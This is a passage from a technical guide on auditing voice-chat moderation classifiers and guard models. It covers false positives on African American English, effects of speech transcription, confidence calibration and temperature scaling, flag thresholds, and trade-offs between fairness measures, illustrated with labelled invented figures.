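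The dictionary is a more serious problem. It matched an average of 434 expressions in each interview with an African American speaker and 480 in each interview with a white Ohioan, or about one per sentence in both collections. Many of the entries must be words and phrases that most Americans use. Therefore, even if these expressions affect the score, that does not show that speaking AAE affects it.

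The regression also included each speaker's group. After the controls, group had a significant effect in the tweets but not in the interviews. The interview result is mildly reassuring for anyone who classifies speech, but the controls for grammar may have absorbed some of the effect of dialect. No one labeled the utterances for harm, so the study can't provide a false positive rate for any of its collections.

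### Which features survive transcription

ASR software writes words in standard spelling, so it should usually turn a spoken "fuhgit" into "forget". Detoxify's score for that sentence would then fall from 0.76 to about 0.03. This could remove much of the bias found on written AAE. In the collection that Resende's team drew its tweets from, more than 18% of the terms in African American tweets were not in a standard English dictionary.

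Other features can survive. These are expectations based on how ASR works, and an operator should check them against its own transcripts:

| Feature | What the ASR software may write | Does the classifier still receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation ("dat", "fuhgit") | "that", "forget" | Rarely |
| Missing "is" ("she at work") | "she at work" or "she's at work" | Sometimes |
| Habitual *be* ("he be winning") | "he be winning" or "he'll be winning" | Sometimes, or with a new meaning |
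| Double negative ("ain't nobody") | The same words | Usually |
| "His ass" for "him" | The same words, unless the software masks profanity | Usually |
| Reclaimed slur | The slur, perhaps in its hostile spelling | Usually |

The case in the last row could cause more false positives on transcripts than on tweets. In writing, people often distinguish the reclaimed n-word from the hostile one by its ending. An ASR system that always chose the same spelling would erase that distinction, and the classifier would have no other sign of who was speaking to whom.

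Martin and Tang (2020) chose the habitual *be* for a study of automatic speech recognition (ASR) because it sounds the same as other uses of "be" that don't change form. If ASR software makes more mistakes around the habitual form, the grammar is a more likely cause than the sound of the word.

An operator can measure the effect of standard spelling by having the classifier score three versions of each remark. The first uses spelling that reflects the speaker's pronunciation, the second is a reference transcript with standard spelling and the speaker's own grammar, and the third is the ASR transcript. A drop from the first score to the second shows how much the nonstandard spelling raised the score. Any change from the second to the third comes from transcription errors or from grammar that the software has "corrected".

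### Newer models

A general language model prompted to judge harm may still flag AAE more often than standard English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 20 short messages, each in a standard English and an AAE version. Eighteen models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often. The average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 models were also more likely to detect anger in the AAE versions.

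All the models judged the same 20 pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If two or three AAE versions were harsher than their counterparts, most models' results would shift in the same direction. Törnberg produced the AAE versions by applying a list of nine grammatical and pronunciation features, and does not report asking AAE speakers to check them. The features included "gon'" and endings such as "-in'", which ASR software might well write in full.

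All the messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so some of the "toxic" labels may have been right. The 9-point gap is therefore not a difference in false positive rates. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, so an operator using a newer one will have to test it separately.

Dorn and colleagues measured false positives for anger rather than harm. They used 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014, about half of which had many features of African American English (AAE). SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini's false positive rate was 2.8 times as high on tweets with many AAE features as on those with few.

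Three AAE speakers labeled the tweets with many AAE features, while a larger group that included people who don't speak AAE labeled the rest. This difference could distort the comparison, but it probably doesn't exaggerate false positives on AAE. The AAE speakers generally reported more anger than the other annotators, which would leave fewer tweets on which a model could wrongly detect it. SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the researchers counted anger as present at any score of 0.05 or more.

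The study also found that the n-word and the "his ass" construction affected the emotion labels from models and from annotators who didn't speak AAE more than those from AAE speakers. Both features are likely to remain in speech transcripts.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited three guard models and four filters that developers use to clean training data. Their results cover sentences that mention people of different genders and regional origins, not sentences in different dialects. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

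The sentences used to calculate these percentages came from the web, and at least one training-data filter had already flagged each of them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversation. The rates also include correct flags. An operator therefore can't use them to estimate how often Llama Guard would wrongly flag an AAE speaker.

Dialect can also make a safety system more lenient. Haq and Saldías found that two language models refused fewer requests when the instructions were in AAE or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. They measured refusals, though, rather than classifier scores. An auditor testing a dialect such as Scottish or Nigerian English shouldn't assume the size or direction of the effect.

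### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is the same statement in two dialects, so a difference in topic can't explain a difference in score. The easiest way to make many pairs is to have software translate standard English into the dialect, but this can produce misleading results.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. All 17 scored standard English texts higher than machine translations of those texts into AAE. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written pairs also came from different sources and lacked the prompts that reward models expect, so translation may not explain the whole change. Even so, an auditor with only the machine-translated pairs would have reported a much more consistent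 bias.

A classifier may plausibly be reacting to the translations' unnatural wording instead of the dialect. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated one of the translation tools 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning of social media posts but 3.01 for naturalness.

Translation can also hide a bias by leaving out features that real speakers use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research showing that artificial AAE understates the effects of the real dialect. Its own dataset therefore starts from 17,479 tweets in AAE. A language model translated each tweet into standard English and then back into AAE, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000.

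The return translation helps to detect changes in meaning. If *y* is the classifier's verdict on each version, the study measures

$$\text{cDGI} = \Pr\left(y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{standard}} \mid y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{back}}\right)$$

where "back" is the version translated into standard English and back again. In words, the researchers keep only tweets whose verdict survives the round trip, then count how often the standard English version gets that verdict too. They also require the native speakers to have judged the return translation natural. When the language model Gemma 3 classified sentiment, the two dialects got the same verdict for 85% of tweets without these restrictions and 87% with them, so changes in meaning probably caused little of the disagreement.

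The measure treats a new flag and a lost flag alike, so an auditor who applies it to harm classification should count the two separately. Keeping only stable verdicts also removes many sentences with scores close to the threshold, where a small dialect effect is most likely to change the verdict. The result may therefore make the classifier look more reliable than it is.

For speech, the auditor can start with harmless remarks in the dialect, taken from real recordings. People who speak both the dialect and standard English write a standard English version of each. Other speakers, who haven't seen the classifier's scores, check that the two versions mean the same thing, sound natural and are equally friendly. The auditor drops any pair that fails.

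Changing one feature at a time then shows what the classifier reacts to. In this example, with invented scores, the game player's remark gradually loses its AAE features:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| He cold with that sniper. He be killing me every round. | 0.66 |
| He's cold with that sniper. He be killing me every round. | 0.64 |
| He's cold with that sniper. He kills me every round. | 0.57 |
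| He's good with that sniper. He kills me every round. | 0.56 |
| He's good with that sniper. He beats me every round. | 0.08 |

The grammar adds 0.09 to the score, but the classifier would flag the player at a threshold of 0.5 even in standard English. Replacing "kills" with "beats" changes the score by far the most. In this case the operator should first fix the classifier's handling of game talk, which would help players of every dialect.

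### Measuring natural speech

Matched pairs show whether dialect affects a score, but not how often it leads to a false flag in actual use. The auditor needs a random sample of real, harmless recordings from each group to measure that. Speakers should say which dialects they use. Many people switch between dialects, so someone who knows the dialect should note whether its features appear in each clip.

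The same annotators should label clips from both groups, to avoid the uneven labeling in the anger study. They should know both dialects and work from the audio. The auditor then runs the paired test for each group. These counts are invented:

| Speakers | Harmless clips | Flagged on ASR transcript | Flagged on reference transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 3,000 | 120 (4.0%) | 96 (3.2%) |
| Standard English | 3,000 | 60 (2.0%) | 54 (1.8%) |

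AAE speakers get twice as many false flags as the other group. Perfect transcripts would reduce the gap in false-flag rates from 2.0 percentage points to 1.4, so most of the gap comes from the classifier. An operator who looked only at ASR's higher error rate on AAE might have spent the whole budget on transcription.

The uncertainty of the gap depends on both samples:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

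Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two false positive rates, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of clips. With the ASR transcripts, the margin is about 0.9 points, so the true gap is probably between 1.1 and 2.9 points. If each person contributed ten clips and the verdicts on each person's clips had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow to about 1.4 points.

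The auditor should also measure recall on harmful clips for each group, because a classifier with equal false positive rates could still miss more threats from one group. Calibration can differ by group too, so the auditor needs to check the scores separately.

### Differences in swearing and topic

A difference in FPR between dialect groups may have causes other than dialect. One group may swear more, or talk more about topics that the classifier tends to flag. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted a large set of labeled tweets by topic and estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. Some topics were both strongly associated with AAE and unusually likely to be labeled abusive. A classifier trained on data like these could learn to flag those topics, and would then flag AAE speakers more often regardless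 of their grammar.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. The tweets weren't matched for topic, and Ghimire calculated the false positive rate by assuming that all 20,000 were harmless, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Any abusive tweet that the model correctly flagged therefore counted as a false positive.

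Having people confirm that every item is harmless removes that error, but casual swearing may still be more common in one group. The auditor can estimate its effect by sorting the clips into categories and giving both groups the same mix:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_k w_k \times \text{FPR}_k$$

FPR<sub>*k*</sub> is the AAE speakers' rate in category *k*, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of the other group's clips in that category. Suppose the 6,000 clips from the invented audit divide like this:

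| Speakers | Clips with swearing | Flagged | Clips without swearing | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 600 | 72 (12%) | 2,400 | 48 (2%) |
| Standard English | 300 | 33 (11%) | 2,700 | 27 (1%) |

Only a tenth of the standard English clips contain swearing. If the same were true of the AAE speakers' clips, their FPR would be 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%, instead of 4%. The difference in swearing therefore accounts for half of the 2-point gap, and the other half remains when both groups have the same share of clips with swearing. The same calculation works for topics.

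The adjusted rate is useful for finding the cause, but it shouldn't replace the original rate. All 120 flags on AAE speakers were mistakes, including the 72 on clips with swearing, because annotators had judged every clip harmless. Some of that "swearing" may be part of the dialect, such as "his ass" for "him" or a reclaimed slur. Adjusting for those words would remove part of the bias the audit is meant to measure.

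## Checking whether confidence scores can be trusted

An operator may use a classifier's scores as well as its verdicts, for instance by muting a player automatically when a flag scores 0.98 and sending a flag that scores 0.6 to a reviewer. This works only if flags with higher scores are right more often. If the operator also takes 0.98 to mean a 2% risk of muting someone by mistake, the classifier has to be calibrated.

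### Where the score comes from

A guard model's score comes from the raw values, or logits, that it gives the words "unsafe" and "safe", and only the difference between them matters:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. A score below 0.5 is a "safe" verdict, and its confidence is 1 minus the score. For example, a score of 0.03 is a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence.

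The formula ignores the probability the model gave to words other than "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 2%, "safe" 0.04% and other words the remaining 97.96%, the score would still be 0.98. An operator running its own guard model can log the total probability of other words and treat a high value as a warning.

Training tends to make the difference between the logits too large. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that training penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Even after the model classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident about them. It is then just as confident about new examples, including those it gets wrong. During one phase of training, the error rate of one of their image classifiers fell from 29% to 27%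 while its probabilities got worse.

Earlier research had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on binary decisions. Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network was still well calibrated, with average confidence that closely matched its accuracy, but a 110-layer network was far more confident than accurate. They could not prove what caused the change, but calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider.

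### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, an auditor collects verdicts that people have checked, sorts them into bands by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

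Here *M* is the number of bands, *n*<sub>*m*</sub> is the number of items in band *m*, and *N* is the total. In this invented example, the ECE of 1,000 verdicts is 0.071, or 7.1%:

| Confidence band | Items | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.049 |

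A classifier can have a low overall expected calibration error (ECE) and still be badly calibrated for one group. Suppose it judges 900 items in mainstream English and 100 in a dialect, all with a confidence of 0.95. It classifies 95% of the mainstream items and 65% of the dialect items correctly. Overall, it is right 920 times in 1,000, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. For the dialect alone, the gap is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30.

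The ECE can similarly hide errors when harmful clips are rare. Suppose a classifier labels 9,700 of 10,000 clips "safe" with an average confidence of 0.99, and 99% of those labels are right. It flags the other 300 with an average confidence of 0.95, but only 68% of the flags are right. The ECE is about 0.008, which looks excellent even though nearly a third of the flags are wrong. An auditor should calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for flagged items, as well as for each group of speakers.

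Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a useless model can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). If 3% of clips are harmful, a classifier that gives every clip a score of 0.03 is perfectly calibrated and never flags anything. ECE is informative only alongside recall and the false positive rate.

Small samples tend to raise ECE. In a band of ten items with a confidence of 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. With 1,000 items, the average would be about 0.01. Because ECE ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. An auditor comparing 900 mainstream items with 100 dialect items should calculate ECE on random samples of 100 mainstream items, or compare average confidence with accuracy in each group without using bands.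 The 0.30 gap in the dialect example is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 65% of 100 items is about nine percentage points.

### How guard models perform

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks of written prompts and chatbot responses. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

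In the study, WildGuard classified jailbreaks (prompts written to get around an AI system's safeguards) well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of that ECE must come from correct verdicts that had too little confidence. This is because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Some real attacks would therefore have scores not far above 0.5, and an operator with a high threshold would miss them.

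Many confident errors are failures to flag harm. On one set of prompts, the first Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe prompts and missed 60.9% of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.4% and missed 34.9%. An operator who worries only about false "unsafe" labels with 0.98 confidence may overlook these models' more common error, which is labeling a threat "safe" with the same confidence.

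Calibration also depends on where the text comes from. When Liu's team grouped responses to jailbreaks by the chatbot that wrote them, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Each group had fewer than 70 responses, so chance accounts for some of the spread. But the responses were all written English on similar subjects, and they differ less from one another than from speech transcripts.

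### Errors made with high confidence

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely they are, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption makes the hidden words more likely, rather than a direct prediction of the word "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers expected this method to make the model base its verdict on the whole text instead of a few alarming words.

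They measured ECE and also log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. A harmless item scored 0.6 adds 0.9 to the total before averaging, one scored 0.99 adds 4.6, and one scored 0.9999 adds 9.2. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks for LLaDA-Guard and six of its rivals. The last column covers one of the seven, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito":

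| Guard model | ECE | Log loss | ECE on harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 | 23.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 0.35 | 29.5% |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.50 | 30.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 23.5% |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high. By log loss, Llama Guard 4's scores were worse than giving every item a score of 0.5, which would produce a loss of 0.69. It must have made some errors with near certainty, and these have little effect on ECE.

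LLaDA-Guard had the best averages, but both Llama Guards were better calibrated on the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Of the seven sets, those prompts are the closest to a player saying "He be killing me every round". LLaDA-Guard correctly classified 87.9% of them, compared with 94.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 77.0% for WildGuard. By default, LLaDA-Guard also evaluates each text six times, while most guard models do so once, and the extra computation could be a problem for live voice chat.

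Lek's team also measured the share of all items that each model got wrong with over 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard's rate was low and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher, but the team shows these rates only in a plot. A model that is rarely this confident will do well on this measure even if many of its confident verdicts are wrong. An auditor should therefore also calculate these errors as a share of the verdicts made with over 90% confidence. If 8,000 of 10,000 verdicts are that confident and 400 of those are wrong, the errors are 4% of all items but 5% of the confident verdicts.

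A single phrase can produce most of a model's confidence. When the team revealed prompts a little at a time, several guard models jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. A monitor that scores a live transcript could do the same, and flag someone before the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

Unfamiliar language may also get extreme scores. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text gave a score of 0.99 to a Bible passage about what people may eat and how much of their harvest to set aside. The researchers picked the passage because of its high score, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Archaic language is one possible cause, but the passage also includes "Thou shalt not seethe a kid in his mother's milk", and the classifier might associate "kid" with a child rather than a young goat.

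### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard remedy for overconfidence. It divides the difference between the logits by a number *T*, called the temperature:

$$p_T(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, a logit difference of 4 gives a score of 0.98. At a temperature of 2, the difference is halved to 2 and the score falls to 0.88. Temperatures above 1 move scores toward 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labeled examples. Guo and colleagues found this adjustment surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

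Temperature scaling changes the scores without changing their order. Suppose a harmless remark in African American English (AAE) has a logit difference of 4, while a real threat that the ASR software has partly garbled has a difference of 3:

| Item | Difference | Score at *T* = 1 | Score at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AAE remark | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Real threat | 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The harmless remark still has a higher score than the threat, so any threshold low enough to catch the threat will also flag the remark, whatever the temperature. Scores also stay on the same side of 0.5, so an operator using 0.5 as the threshold would get the same flags as before.

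A single temperature can't calibrate two groups with different accuracy either. In the earlier example, the classifier had a confidence of 0.95 on all 1,000 items and was correct on 92% of them. The best temperature for the pooled data is about 1.2, which lowers every confidence to 0.92. The pooled ECE is now zero, but the classifier is still correct on only 65% of the dialect items, a gap of 0.27 that can't be seen from the pooled ECE alone.

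Using a separate temperature for each dialect would close both gaps, but the system would have to classify each speaker's dialect and would sometimes get it wrong. It would also treat people differently because of their dialect.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects a model's tendency to prefer one answer before it has any content to judge. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced the method to make prompted language models more accurate, not better calibrated. In one test of sorting news articles by topic, it raised a large model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. The operator gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A" or a single space, and records the probabilities *b* that it assigns to each label. Every later probability is then divided by the one for the blank input, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

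$$p'(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})/b_{\text{unsafe}}}{p(\text{unsafe})/b_{\text{unsafe}} + p(\text{safe})/b_{\text{safe}}}$$

With two labels, this amounts to subtracting the blank input's logit difference from every item's. All the logit differences shift by the same amount, so the scores again stay in the same order, but unlike temperature scaling, the method can move a score across 0.5. It needs no labeled examples.

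The correction's effect depends heavily on how the model scores a blank input. Liu's team found that WildGuard gave a single space a score of 0.005. The correction therefore moves any score above 0.005 to above 0.5, and turns a score of 0.05 into 0.91. It raised WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. An operator who applied it and kept a threshold of 0.5 could flag a great deal of harmless speech.

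For the other five models tested on prompts, contextual calibration reduced average ECE, but by no more than three points. On chatbot responses, it made seven of the nine models worse. *Batch Calibration* (2023) suggests why blank inputs can mislead when a task involves more than one piece of text. A model may output "yes" when the task is to determine whether one text follows from another and both are "N/A", because they match. A transcript with several speakers could pose a similar problem, since there is no obvious blank version of a conversation.

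A classifier can flag even a blank input. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, another of the nine models, gave a single space a score of 0.71. If ASR software returns an empty transcript for a silent clip, the operator should skip the classifier.

Batch calibration replaces the blank with the model's average score on a batch of real, unlabeled items. Operators have plenty of transcripts for such a batch, but the method works badly when one label is much more common than the other. If the average score is 0.03 because harm is rare, an item that originally scored 0.03 ends up at 0.5. On a benchmark made up entirely of unsafe prompts, batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%.

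All these methods except contextual calibration with a fixed blank input need data that resemble what the classifier will process in use. Temperature scaling and contextual calibration also need the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

### From clean text to transcripts

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to fit the temperature came from the same source as the test examples. Ovadia's team tested cases where the sources differed by fitting temperatures on normal photographs and then distorting the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept ECE low under slight distortion, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better under distortion, and five networks provided most of the benefit.

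Guard models show a similar weakness on written text. Liu's team fitted a temperature on one benchmark and used it on prompts from another, then repeated the test with a temperature fitted on just 100 examples from the second benchmark's own training data. The figures are ECE:

| Guard model | No adjustment | Temperature from another benchmark | Temperature from 100 matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
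| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

Fitting the temperature on a hundred examples that matched the test data improved calibration far more than fitting it on a whole benchmark of a different kind, although all three models remained poorly calibrated. On chatbot responses, the temperature from the other benchmark made the calibration of Llama Guard 2 and 3 slightly worse than no adjustment.

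A change of format can cause much larger errors. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of Qwen3Guard and found an ECE of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 40% to 49% on records of AI agents' actions and on cases with unfamiliar written policies. After further training on several formats, but before any adjustment to its confidence scores, the model's average ECE on the unfamiliar tests was 30%. Temperature scaling reduced that to 18.5% and contextual calibration to 15.3%, both still higher than the original model's ECE on ordinary text. These tests changed the content as well as the format, and the change from chat messages to speech transcripts may be smaller or larger.

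None of these studies measured calibration on ASR transcripts or separately by dialect, so applying their findings to speech is an inference. Suppose that on clean text a classifier has a logit difference of 4 and is right 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 gives the correct confidence, 0.88. If transcription errors lower its accuracy to 75% but leave the logits unchanged, the adjusted confidence is 13 percentage points too high, and the right temperature would be about 3.6. The errors could also shrink the logit difference, as they may have done for the Llama judge that Ivry and Watanabe tested, and then a temperature of 2 might be too high. Contextual calibration with a blank input would apply the same correction to transcripts as to clean text, because the blank contains no ASR errors or dialect.

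Scores can be useful for ranking even when they are wrong as probabilities. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was right, then tested them on datasets not used in training. The best calibrated model had an expected calibration error of 20.6%, but it scored a right verdict higher than a wrong one about 78% of the time. An operator might reasonably use scores like these to decide which flags people should review first, without treating them as the chance that a flag is correct. Setting the score at which the system acts is a separate decision that requires error rates measured on the operator's own transcripts.

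The same recordings that an auditor collects for the paired test can be used to check calibration on speech. The auditor compares confidence with accuracy for each group, on both the reference transcript and the ASR transcript. These invented figures are for 400 recordings from each group:

| Speakers | Transcript | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Reference | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
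| Standard English | ASR | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| AAE | Reference | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| AAE | ASR | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

Transcription errors add three points to the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy for one group and five for the other, but most of the gap for AAE speakers exists even with perfect transcripts. Better ASR software would therefore still leave the classifier overconfident about AAE speakers. An operator with data like these should use half the speakers to fit a temperature, test it on the other half, and report the remaining gap for each group.

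## Setting thresholds and deciding what a flag may trigger

Suppose a service processes a million utterances, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall catches 900 harmful utterances and misses 100. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. At an FPR of 2%, it produces 19,980 false flags and precision falls to about 4%.

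Roblox's model had a precision of 68% at an FPR of 1% because about 3% of its test clips were harmful, compared with 0.1% here. If *r* is recall, *f* is the FPR and *π* is the share of items that are harmful (the base rate), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

This classifier would need an FPR of about 0.09% for half its flags to be right, and about 0.01% for nine in ten to be right. By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor would have to test 30,000 harmless clips with no false positives to support a claim of 0.01%.

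### How flags add up for one speaker

A player may say 50 things in a few rounds of a game. If all of them are harmless, the FPR is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

One speaker's errors are not independent, because the same voice, microphone, dialect and favorite expressions keep coming back. Suppose a tenth of speakers have an FPR of 10% and the rest have none. The overall FPR is still 1%, but the flags fall differently:

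| Errors | Speakers with at least one flag in 50 utterances | Speakers with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39% | 1.4% |
| Concentrated on a tenth of speakers | 10% | 8.9% |

Fewer people get a flag when errors are concentrated, but a rule that suspends anyone with three flags would suspend about six times as many people as it would if the errors were spread out. A second or third flag may only repeat the first mistake, even though it looks like confirmation.

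A rule that suspends speakers after three flags also magnifies differences in error rates between dialects. In the invented dialect audit, the FPR was 4% for AAE speakers and 2% for speakers of standard English. Even if errors were independent within each group, 32% of the AAE speakers and 8% of the others would collect at least three flags in 50 harmless utterances, so a twofold difference in FPR would become a fourfold difference in suspension rates.

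The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on the duties of online platforms. Under Article 23 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform deciding whether to suspend someone for frequently posting manifestly illegal content must consider the number of such items, the share of the person's posts they make up, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. Considering the share protects people who talk a lot, since three flags in 3,000 utterances are weaker evidence than three in 50. It does little for a speaker whose dialect the classifier misjudges, because a high share of that person's utterances will be flagged too.

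### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold removes false flags but misses more harm. These invented figures continue the example of a million utterances:

| Threshold | Harm caught | Harm missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 200 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| 0.98 | 300 | 700 | 100 | 75% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 avoids about 60 false flags for each additional harmful utterance missed. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 avoids only 15, and the last step avoids 3. An operator who considers a missed harmful utterance as bad as 20 false flags should stop at 0.7.

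More generally, if a false flag costs *c*<sub>F</sub> and a missed threat costs *c*<sub>M</sub>, an item is worth flagging when its probability of being harmful is above

$$\frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

With costs of 1 and 20, that is 4.8%. The operator could set the threshold at 0.048 if the scores were calibrated, but in this example they are far from it, because only 1.6% of the utterances scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 are harmful. The operator has to measure that share on labeled recordings from the service.

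### One threshold and two groups of speakers

A single threshold produces different FPRs whenever harmless remarks from one group tend to score higher. Even a small difference in scores can double the FPR. If the logit differences for harmless remarks are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, an FPR of 4% for AAE and 2% for the other group means that the AAE mean is only 0.3 standard deviations higher.

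Raising the threshold by one standard deviation would reduce the two rates to about 0.30% and 0.11%. The gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.2, but AAE speakers would go from being twice as likely to get a false flag to 2.6 times as likely. An operator could truthfully report this as either an improvement or a setback, so an audit should give both rates.

A single threshold for everyone is simple to explain and doesn't require the system to know anyone's dialect. The objection is that the same score means different things for different speakers, so one group gets more of the mistakes.

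The operator could quickly bring both groups to an FPR of 2% without retraining by raising the threshold for AAE. But like separate temperatures, separate thresholds would require the system to guess each speaker's dialect and treat people differently because of it, which may break discrimination law in some countries. The higher threshold would also lower recall for AAE, so the classifier would miss more threats. Many of the people threatened would be AAE speakers themselves, because AAE speakers often talk to each other.

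The best of these options is to switch to a classifier that does not give harmless AAE remarks higher scores, which removes the cause. Building or finding one takes time and dialect data, and it has to pass the same audit because it may be worse for some other group. Until it is ready, an operator can keep one threshold and stop using flags for automatic penalties.

### Why fairness measures conflict

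Even a much better classifier can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

$$\text{FPR} = \text{recall} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in a 2017 paper on scores that predict reoffending. Suppose recall is 90% and precision is 50% in two groups, but 1% of one group's utterances are harmful and 2% of the other's. The FPRs must then be 0.9% and 1.8%. Making them equal would require unequal recall or unequal precision.

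Calibration runs into the same difficulty. If scores are calibrated within a group, the average score equals the share of harmful items. Let *h* be the average score of harmful items and *l* that of harmless ones:

$$\pi = \pi h + (1-\pi)\,l \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{l}{1-h}$$

If *h* and *l* are the same in both groups, *π* must be too, unless the classifier is perfect, with *h* at 1 and *l* at 0. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2016.

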